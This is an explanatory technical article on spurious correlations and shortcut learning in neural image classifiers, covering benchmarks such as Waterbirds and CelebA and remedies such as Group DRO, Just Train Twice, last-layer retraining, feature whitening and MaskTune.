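# Spurious correlations in neural networks and how decomposing inputs into parts reduces them

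## What a spurious correlation is and how reliance on it is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Neural networks often rely on such features because ordinary training does not distinguish a feature that determines the label from one that merely tends to accompany it. The resulting network can score well on data that resemble its training set and fail where the association does not hold. One family of remedies splits the input, or something the network computes from it, into parts, then removes, replaces or recombines the parts that carry the association.

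The usual test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasted each bird onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of pictures for each combination of bird and background.

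| Combination | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |

A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95.0%). It would misclassify every landbird over water and every waterbird over land.

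A land background also predicts the type of bird more reliably than a water background does. Based on the figures in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), 98.4% of images with a land background show landbirds, while only 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Waterbirds on land are at the greatest disadvantage because the misleading clue is strongest for them and the fewest examples contradict it.

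### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The bird is the *core feature* of these pictures, the one that determines the label. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the label but doesn't determine it. Many papers call these features "causal" and "non-causal". A *shortcut* is a model's decision rule that predicts the label from a spurious feature. A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The correlation holds in the *majority groups* but not in the rarer *minority groups*. *Group labels* are annotations that identify each example's group. They take effort to produce, and methods differ a good deal in how many they need.

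Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where x is a picture, y its label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. Groups do not appear in the sum, and the 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2% of its terms. The same weighting carries over to evaluation. If A stands for the accuracy on group g and α for that group's share of the data, then

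$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} A_g$$

Worst-group accuracy is the main measure in this literature, as *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) notes, because a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on Waterbirds with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. That group has only a 1.2% share, so errors on 40% of it lower the average by less than half a point. The network classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, so the weakness showed only on new images.

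The same network can have two quite different average accuracies on Waterbirds, depending on how the groups are weighted. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so that the small groups contain enough pictures for a decent estimate. If every test picture counts equally, the background-only rule would score 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the *training* set, which puts the rule back at 95%. They also balanced the validation set, the held-out data for choosing settings such as the learning rate. They warn that a skewed validation set, which most practitioners would have, would make that choice harder and noisier.

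Reported ERM baselines also vary. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report ERM worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in their main experiment, 63.7% with more tuning, and 6.7% when training stops after one pass through the data. The network trained for one pass still averaged 93.8% accuracy, close to what the background alone would give. *ExMap* reports ERM worst-group accuracy of 76.8% for the same architecture and dataset. A claimed gain of 20 points over ERM therefore means little without knowing how the ERM baseline was trained and how accurate it was.

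Worst-group accuracy is also indirect, because it shows which groups a model fails on but not why. A more direct test is to change the spurious feature and measure the effect on accuracy. *ExMap* reports that removing the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images, leaving only the birds, reduced the ERM network's mean accuracy from 98.1% to 44.2%. A network that used only the bird should lose no accuracy, but some of the drop may have occurred because birds on blank backgrounds are unlike anything in the training set.

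When images contain several spurious features, researchers can measure the accuracy gap for each. UrbanCars is a dataset of city and country cars in which the background and a second object usually match the type of car. *ExMap* reports that ERM's accuracy drops by 8.2 points when only the background is unusual, by 14.2 when only the second object is, and by 69.0 when both are. The joint drop is about three times the sum of the separate ones, so testing one feature at a time can badly understate how much a model depends on the pair.

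### The hidden link between background and label

*Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for recombining parts of training images. It describes the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Two unobserved variables, C and S, stand for the core and spurious content of a scene. C causes a visible core part C̃, such as the bird, and S causes a visible spurious part S̃, such as the background. Together, the visible parts make up the image. Only the core part has an arrow to the label Y.

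With those arrows alone, background and label would be unrelated. The correlation enters through another hidden variable, E, which has arrows to both C and S. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues take E to be mainly sample selection, meaning whatever process led to these examples being in the dataset and others not. It opens a path from the background to the label:

S̃ ← S ← E → C → C̃ → Y

Knowing either the background or the label now helps predict the other, although the background does not cause the label along this path. Swapping a picture's background would not change its label.

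The path can be broken in two places. Rebalancing the groups breaks it at one of them by removing the influence of E. Once waterbirds are as common on land as on water, the background carries no information about the bird. Simple rebalancing requires group labels and can discard most of the data. Cutting every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images. Methods that reweight examples or losses keep all the data. One of them is Group DRO, the worst-group training method that Sagawa and colleagues were studying when they built the dataset.

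The other way is to intervene on the spurious part, which removes the arrow from S to S̃. A photograph of a gull keeps the label "waterbird" when its background is replaced with a forest, however the original photograph was selected. The intervention helps most when the new background rarely occurs with that label, because it then creates a new minority-group example. This requires no group labels, but a person or program must determine which pixels are the bird and which are the background, and a mistake there produces an image with the wrong label.

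*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a different causal account of the same bird example. In this account, the bird's characteristics cause both its habitat and its classification as a waterbird or landbird, with no separate selection variable. This makes those characteristics a *confounder* in the strict sense, a common cause of two correlated things. The difference hardly matters for the remedies, because changing the background doesn't change the label under either account. It does affect terminology, because many machine-learning papers call the spurious feature itself a "confounder", which the survey advises against.

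### Spurious parts and spurious attributes

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues distinguish spurious *parts* of an image, such as the background in Waterbirds, from spurious *attributes* of an object, such as the colour of a digit. They designed their method only for parts, which occupy their own region and can be cut away.

Colored MNIST shows why attributes are harder to handle. In the version that *ExMap* uses, the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is greater than four, and 99% of the larger digits are red while 99% of the smaller ones are green. ERM's accuracy is 99.3% on average and 39.6% on the worst group. Any mask that keeps the digit also keeps its colour, so cutting and pasting regions cannot separate shape from colour.

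Three more datasets recur alongside Waterbirds:

- **Dominoes** joins two small images, a photograph of a car or truck and a handwritten zero or one, and the label is the vehicle. The digit matches the label with a 90% correlation, which makes it a spurious part with a perfectly clean border.
- **MetaShift**, in the version that Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues use, asks whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, with objects and surroundings such as sofas, beds, benches and bikes as the spurious features. The test pictures come from surroundings that never occur in training, so a model also has to cope with novelty.
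- **CelebA** consists of celebrity portraits, and the label is whether the hair is blond, with gender as the spurious feature. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

The following ERM results come from the comparison by Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM average accuracy | ERM worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.6% | 70.8% |
| CelebA | 96.0% | 41.7% |
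| MetaShift | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Dominoes | 88.5% | 72.8% |

CelebA has the widest gap of the four and divides least cleanly into relevant and spurious parts. It resembles Waterbirds in that one can infer gender from the face, which is a separate part from the hair. But the hair has spurious attributes of its own. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues counted 14,176 people who were bald or wore a hat among the 172,616 without blond hair (about 8%), against 166 among the 29,983 with blond hair (about 0.6%). Wavy hair is also more common among blond people, at 46% against 29%. A method that isolated the hair perfectly would still pass these cues to the classifier.

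The shortcut in CelebA also works differently from the one in Waterbirds. Only 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in the training set are blond. A rule based only on gender would therefore do best to answer "not blond" for everyone, which would score 85.1%, the same as a rule that used no information about the image. Gender helps only when combined with the hair's appearance, as a reason to doubt that a fair-haired man is blond. Accuracy estimates for blond men are rough because the test set contains only 180 of them. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one ERM result on this group, an accuracy of 47.8%, so a difference of two or three points between methods on CelebA may be noise.

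### Disagreement over the word "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it comes from coincidence or a common cause rather than from one variable causing the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that 12 of them (4%) relied on a causal definition. The most common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails to generalize to new data (44% of papers), that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could be counted under more than one reason.

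A correlation can be spurious by one criterion and not by another. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides, whose range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable and would work well enough for prediction. They also discuss toxicity detection. Online abuse falls disproportionately on minority groups, so a mention of such a group is a stable sign of a toxic post. People still do not want a filter to use that sign, because it would also penalize harmless posts that mention those groups.

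Stability is also an incomplete standard because no model generalizes to every conceivable dataset. On the strictest reading, every correlation would be spurious, since each must fail on some dataset. Bell and Wang object that papers rarely specify which new data they mean. This is a fair criticism of the literature, but it applies less to benchmarks such as Waterbirds, whose groups define the shift being tested. Even so, defining the groups does not show whether the designers chose the right feature to worry about.

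The *Navigating Shortcuts* survey defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Which features are spurious therefore depends on the purpose. If the purpose were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The survey distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others arise from sampling, as when one photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. A larger and more representative sample should weaken the second kind but would leave the first in place.

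The survey also disputes an earlier definition by Ye and colleagues, which requires a spurious feature to be non-predictive of the label, on the grounds that a spurious correlation can be perfect. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, the background would predict the label without error. Both minority groups would be empty, so rebalancing would be impossible, and no one could tell from the training labels alone whether the task was to classify birds or backgrounds.

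## Why networks learn shortcuts and how rebalancing the data counters them

Ordinary training often produces a shortcut because the shortcut is the best answer to the training objective. A small invented example shows how. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature c is the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature s is also +1 or −1, and it agrees with the label 95% of the time, regardless of the noise in c. By Bayes' rule, the evidence from the two features adds up:

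$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)} = 2c + \ln\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)s \approx 2c + 2.94\,s$$

A classifier that answers +1 whenever this sum is positive has the highest average accuracy that anyone can reach with these two features.

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Where s agrees with the label | Where s disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average (2c + 2.94s) | 96% | 99% | 32% |
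| Spurious feature alone | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Core feature alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The classifier with the highest average accuracy gets two thirds of the minority examples wrong, yet its average accuracy is 12 points higher than that of a classifier that uses only the core feature. More data from the same distribution would not help, since ERM with the usual logistic loss converges to the first classifier's weights as the training set grows.

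The weight on s depends only on how often s agrees with the label. It falls from 2.94 to 1.10 if they agree 75% of the time, and to zero if they agree 50% of the time. Rebalancing the groups therefore changes which classifier is best, and on balanced data the best one uses only the core feature. However, accuracy on the original, unbalanced data drops from 96% to 84%.

Noise in the core feature also makes the model rely more on the shortcut. If the noise's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the weight on c would rise from 2 to 8, and accuracy where the features disagree would rise from 32% to about 90%. The *Navigating Shortcuts* survey lists a noisy core feature among the reasons models learn shortcuts.

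### Simplicity bias

Networks also learn shortcuts when better features are available. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find easy features first and sometimes to stop there. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this bias with a version of Dominoes in which the digit matched the vehicle in every image, so either half was enough to identify the class. The vehicle photographs were harder to learn than the digits, but a network trained on them alone still reached 95.4% accuracy.

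To find out which half of each image a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that the replaced half no longer correlated with the label. The network was reduced to guessing when they replaced the digits, but its scores were essentially unchanged when they replaced the photographs. They found the same pattern in four standard image architectures.

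Because both halves predicted the label perfectly, networks could ignore the photographs without losing accuracy on ordinary test images. A second experiment showed that networks can learn a shortcut even when it serves the training objective less well. Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which one simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones each allowed 100%. The simple feature required only a single straight boundary, whereas each complex feature required a boundary with six linear pieces. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%, but those trained with it relied on it exclusively and scored about 95%, even after a search over learning rates and other settings.

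The order of learning offers an explanation. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and paused every few epochs (passes through the data) to show it the birds and the backgrounds separately. For landbirds on land, its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. They also proved, for a simplified network, that training learns the spurious feature first when

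$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where β is the strength of each feature and α is the majority groups' share of the data. With the 95% share in Waterbirds, a background signal only 1.12 times as strong as the bird's would satisfy this condition.

The training algorithm also affects the outcome. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, with Muon, a newer one that makes networks learn features at more even rates. Both were tested on images of handwritten digits with a spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its bias toward simple features then favoured the digit, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. The bias is therefore harmful only when the spurious feature is the simpler one.

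The amount of data matters for a related reason. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule p costs L(p) bits to write down, plus D(p) extra bits for each of the N examples that it predicts imperfectly. A learner that minimizes the total, L(p) + N·D(p), switches from a simple spurious rule to a more complex and more accurate core rule once

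$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST, and the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. More data did not always help. When they added a complicated watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did, networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. In the invented example at the start of this section, too, the most accurate classifier is not the robust one. The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate feature, but real networks blend features and shift between them gradually.

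### Measuring reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet

Digits stacked on photographs and the Waterbirds images are both artificial. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues made an early measurement on ordinary photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They then separated each object from its background, using ImageNet's bounding boxes and an automatic outlining program, and recombined the pieces.

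Comparing original photographs with objects on random backgrounds would have confused two effects, since cutting and pasting leaves artefacts of its own. Xiao and colleagues therefore also pasted objects onto backgrounds from *other images of the same class*. The drop from same-class to random-class backgrounds, which they called the background gap, isolates the effect of a misleading background. These are their results for a ResNet-50:

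| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The background gap is 6.0 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 for the other, although their accuracies on the original photographs are almost identical. Pasting alone lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 13.9 points, more than twice the effect of the wrong background. Without the same-class control, the experiment would have greatly overstated its reliance on backgrounds.

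Networks trained only on image backgrounds reached 40–50% accuracy, against 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds carried information about the class. Xiao and colleagues also found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. Training on images with randomly recombined objects and backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs.

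These figures are for classifiers from 2020, but the technique is still used. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) pastes segmented objects onto black, white and random-noise backgrounds to measure how well models recognize the object alone. Using three neutral backgrounds makes the result less likely to depend on a model's unusual response to one of them.

### Group DRO, Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting

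The standard remedies leave the images intact and change how much each one counts. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces ERM's average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, increases it when that group's loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. In the invented example, this objective would drive the weight on s to zero and give 84% accuracy in every group.

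Group DRO can fail when a large network memorizes its training data. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero in all groups and the worst group no longer stands out. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with standard settings, Group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. They fixed this with strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, they raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value. Group DRO then reached 84.6% on the worst group, while ERM with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because it could no longer fit every image and fit the large groups at the expense of the small ones.

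Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test images. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

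Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed, avoids most of that work by guessing which examples need more weight:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set E.
2. Train a new network from the start, counting each example in E λ times:

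$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

The method depends on simplicity bias. Early in training, a network that has learned mainly the background misclassifies images whose backgrounds are misleading. If the first network trains for too long, it memorizes these exceptions and its error set E becomes uninformative. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well.

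Choosing a good stopping point and λ still requires group labels on a validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A tenth of the usual labelled validation set, 119 images, was enough to reach 86.9%, but a twentieth gave 76.0%.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed even less of the training. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network with ERM and then discards its final linear layer. The rest of the network converts each image x into a list of features φ(x). DFR fits a new linear classifier w to those features on a small set B in which every group is equally common:

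$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell(w^\top \phi(x),\, y) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The last term, scaled by λ, penalizes the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, which removes unneeded features from the classifier. To build B, Kirichenko and colleagues kept all validation examples from the smallest group and drew the same number from each other group. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the resulting weights.

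Their comparison, which takes the figures for Group DRO and Just Train Twice from earlier work, gives these accuracies:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group (average) | CelebA, worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
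| DFR | Validation set, for tuning and fitting | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |

All three remedies lower average accuracy, as expected from the invented example. DFR matches Group DRO with far fewer group labels and much less computation. Independent comparisons have found such remedies less effective, with ERM sometimes doing as well.

### What ERM networks already encode

DFR can work only if the features already contain information about the bird, because a new linear layer can only reweight them. Its success suggests that ERM networks encode the core feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and showing them birds on a plain grey background.

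| Background matches the label in training | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The correlation had a large effect on recognition in ordinary images but almost none when birds were shown alone. Even the network trained without any minority examples recognized isolated birds about as well as the one trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background, so a strong background score can outweigh a correct bird score.

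These results are hard to reconcile with the large drop in accuracy that *ExMap* reports for birds without backgrounds. What the experimenters put in place of the removed background may partly explain the difference, so a single test of this kind is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

The Waterbirds networks also had an advantage because they were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on several Dominoes datasets. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear classifier could recover the core feature from the network's features with nearly the best possible accuracy. When the digit always matched the label, the classifier could still recover the core feature if the core half of the image was a second digit or a piece of clothing, even though the networks' own worst-group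 accuracy was 0%. It was much less accurate for cars and trucks, the combination that Shah and colleagues had used. A large gap in difficulty together with a perfect correlation can therefore keep a network from fully learning the core feature.

Retraining the last layer also has limits on larger problems. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Using DFR to retrain only the last layer on texture-altered images raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

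### Whitening features before fitting a linear classifier

If the fault lies in the final weights, it may be possible to correct them without group labels. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to the features of an existing network. Such features vary much more in some directions than in others. The variance along direction k is the eigenvalue λ_k of the features' covariance matrix. If v_k is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, the usual penalty on large weights becomes

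$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Using a direction with a large variance therefore adds little to the penalty. If the background accounts for much of the variation among images, the penalty favours the background over the bird, even when the bird would separate the classes equally well.

Whitening removes this preference by centring the features, rotating them to make them uncorrelated, and dividing each by its standard deviation. The penalty then becomes the unweighted sum of v_k². Scaling the original features to equal variance is not enough, because correlated features can still combine into a direction with a large variance.

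On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over a probe on the raw features. It also helped significantly on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words correlate with the label "contradiction", the difference was not significant. Combining whitening with DFR gave a further gain on Waterbirds but no significant one on the other two datasets. Holstege and colleagues point out that the method assumes high-variance features are the spurious ones, and negation words may not be high-variance features.

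Their artificial data show when whitening should work. Like the invented example, the data have one core and one spurious feature, but the core feature is almost noise-free, the spurious one is five times larger in scale, and there are also many irrelevant features. An ordinary probe uses the large spurious feature to classify the majority and the irrelevant features to memorize the exceptions. Whitening removes the advantage of scale, so the probe uses the core feature instead. Whitening would not help in the invented example, because the classifier there uses s for the information it carries. The classifier that is best on average would make the same predictions after the features were rescaled.

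### Hard objects and missing groups

Just Train Twice treats an error as a sign that an example belongs to a minority group, but an error may also mean that the object is hard to recognize. The assumption is mostly correct in the invented example, where 84% of the best average classifier's errors are minority examples. It is less reliable on Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues found that the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Their figures imply that just over half of the set were waterbirds on water, for which the background matches the correct label.

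The error set also included waterbirds on water, perhaps because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. Removing these examples from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's gain on the Waterbirds dataset seems to come from correcting the imbalance between the two labels. A dataset with equally common labels would not offer this benefit.

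Fazla and Hashemi provide stronger evidence that errors are an unreliable guide to which examples are useful. They trained networks on only a tenth of each dataset, choosing the examples with the largest errors early in training. On Waterbirds this gave 88.1% worst-group accuracy, against 62.2% for a random tenth. But it did much worse than a random tenth on MetaShift (35.2% against 66.0%) and on a version of UrbanCars (28.5% against 51.1%).

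The trouble with a single loss value is that it mixes two kinds of difficulty, a misleading background and a hard object. Fazla and Hashemi separate them with two networks. They train the first to rely on the shortcut, giving more weight after each epoch to the examples it already finds easy. They then freeze it and train a second network f_c with the loss

$$\ell\big(y,\ f_c(x) + \log f_s(x)\big)$$

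where f_s is the first network's predicted probabilities. Since the first network already supplies the shortcut's contribution, the second improves the total mainly by learning what the shortcut misses. Each network's loss, averaged over its training, gives every example one score for spurious difficulty and another for core difficulty. Cumulative loss of this kind approximates how much a network has to memorize an example, hence the "memorization" in the paper's title.

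The method first selects examples with high spurious difficulty, which are probably minority examples, then fills the rest of the subset with majority examples chosen by core difficulty. In small subsets, these range from easy to hard, while larger subsets favour easy objects so that the network is less likely to rely on the background. An ordinary network then trains on the subset. For Waterbirds, a tenth of the data is about 480 images, twice the number of minority images in the whole training set.

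| Dataset | Worst group, all training data | Worst group, selected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars (variant) | 66.0% | 84.3% |

The method uses no group labels for training or validation. On Waterbirds, it came within a point of the 92.7% achieved by using the true group labels to balance a random tenth of the data. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The gain on MetaShift is the least certain, because results varied by more than two points between runs.

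Better selection still doesn't add new examples. There are only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so giving them extra weight means showing the network the same few pictures more often. Even the strongly regularized Group DRO network was 15.4 points less accurate on new pictures from its smallest group than on training pictures from that group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) also confirmed the warning by Sagawa and colleagues that tuning is unreliable when validation sets contain few minority examples.

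When the correlation is perfect, the minority groups are empty, so Group DRO has no loss to compute for them, and the error set of Just Train Twice can contain only hard majority examples. DFR could still use what the network has learned about birds, but it would need a balanced set from another source. Cutting up majority images and recombining their parts can create the missing minority examples.

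## Splitting an image with the classifier's own attribution map

To recombine the parts of an image, a program must first decide which pixels belong to which part. Waterbirds was built using outlines of the birds, but most datasets have no outlines. A program can instead use an *attribution map*, which is computed from a trained classifier's own calculations and estimates how much each pixel raised the score of a class. The map separates regions that the classifier uses from regions that it does not, and either kind can be the core part.

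### Computing the map

A convolutional classifier such as a ResNet-50 turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid responds to one kind of pattern, and a high value in a cell means that the pattern appears near that place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined these grids into a single map for a chosen class c:

1. Take the gradient of the class score y^c with respect to every cell of every feature map A^k. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose.
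2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map, which gives that feature map a weight α_k^c.
3. Add up the feature maps in proportion to their weights and set negative totals to zero (the ReLU function).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

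The methods in this section use "xGradCAM" and cite the Grad-CAM paper for it. The name belongs to a variant from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), which changes the second step so that cells where the pattern is strong count for more in the average. For a ResNet's last feature maps the two give the same result. Such a network averages each feature map over its cells and multiplies the average by a fixed weight w, so its class score (leaving out a constant) is

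$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient is w/Z in every cell, so any average over the cells is also w/Z. The right-hand side also shows what the map means. The class score is a sum with one contribution per cell, and the map shows the positive ones.

The map can split an image only coarsely. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the final grid of a ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 cells, and each cell draws on a much wider area than the square it covers. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well such maps locate objects by drawing a box around the brightest region. Their VGG-16, an older network, classified 69.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly but both classified and located the object correctly in only 43.5%. The box was therefore wrong for more than a third of the photographs that the network classified correctly.

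Setting negative totals to zero also hides evidence against the class. In a picture of a waterbird in a forest, the forest may lower the score for "waterbird", but the map for that class would leave the forest blank, and its influence would show only in a map for "landbird".

### MaskTune

Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, used the map to hide whatever a network had already learned to rely on. They first train a network with ERM and compute a map for each training image, always for the class that the network predicts, even when the prediction is wrong. They then blank out every pixel whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean of its map:

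$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{1}[A \le \mu + 2\sigma] \odot x$$

where A is the map, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Finally, they train the same network for one more epoch on the masked images. With its first clues hidden, the network can keep its loss low only by finding others. The learning rate has to be small, because a larger one, or a second epoch, made the network forget the useful features from its original training.

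The threshold of two standard deviations above the mean score is a compromise. Taghanaki and colleagues found that cutting at the mean, or one standard deviation above it, removed a large portion of the image, while cutting at three removed very little. At two, the mask can cover at most a fifth of an image, whatever the distribution of scores.

The simplest test of MaskTune used handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. In training, a small blue square appeared in the corner of 99% of the lower digits and 1% of the higher ones. One test set reversed the pattern, with the square on all the higher digits and none of the lower. MaskTune did much better on these images than standard training (ERM), and also better than a control that masked random areas. A random mask usually misses the square, so the comparison suggests that the attribution map had highlighted the square.

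MaskTune needs no group labels, even for choosing its settings. But as Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot mask a clue that covers the whole image, such as the faint tint that some cameras and medical devices add to every pixel.

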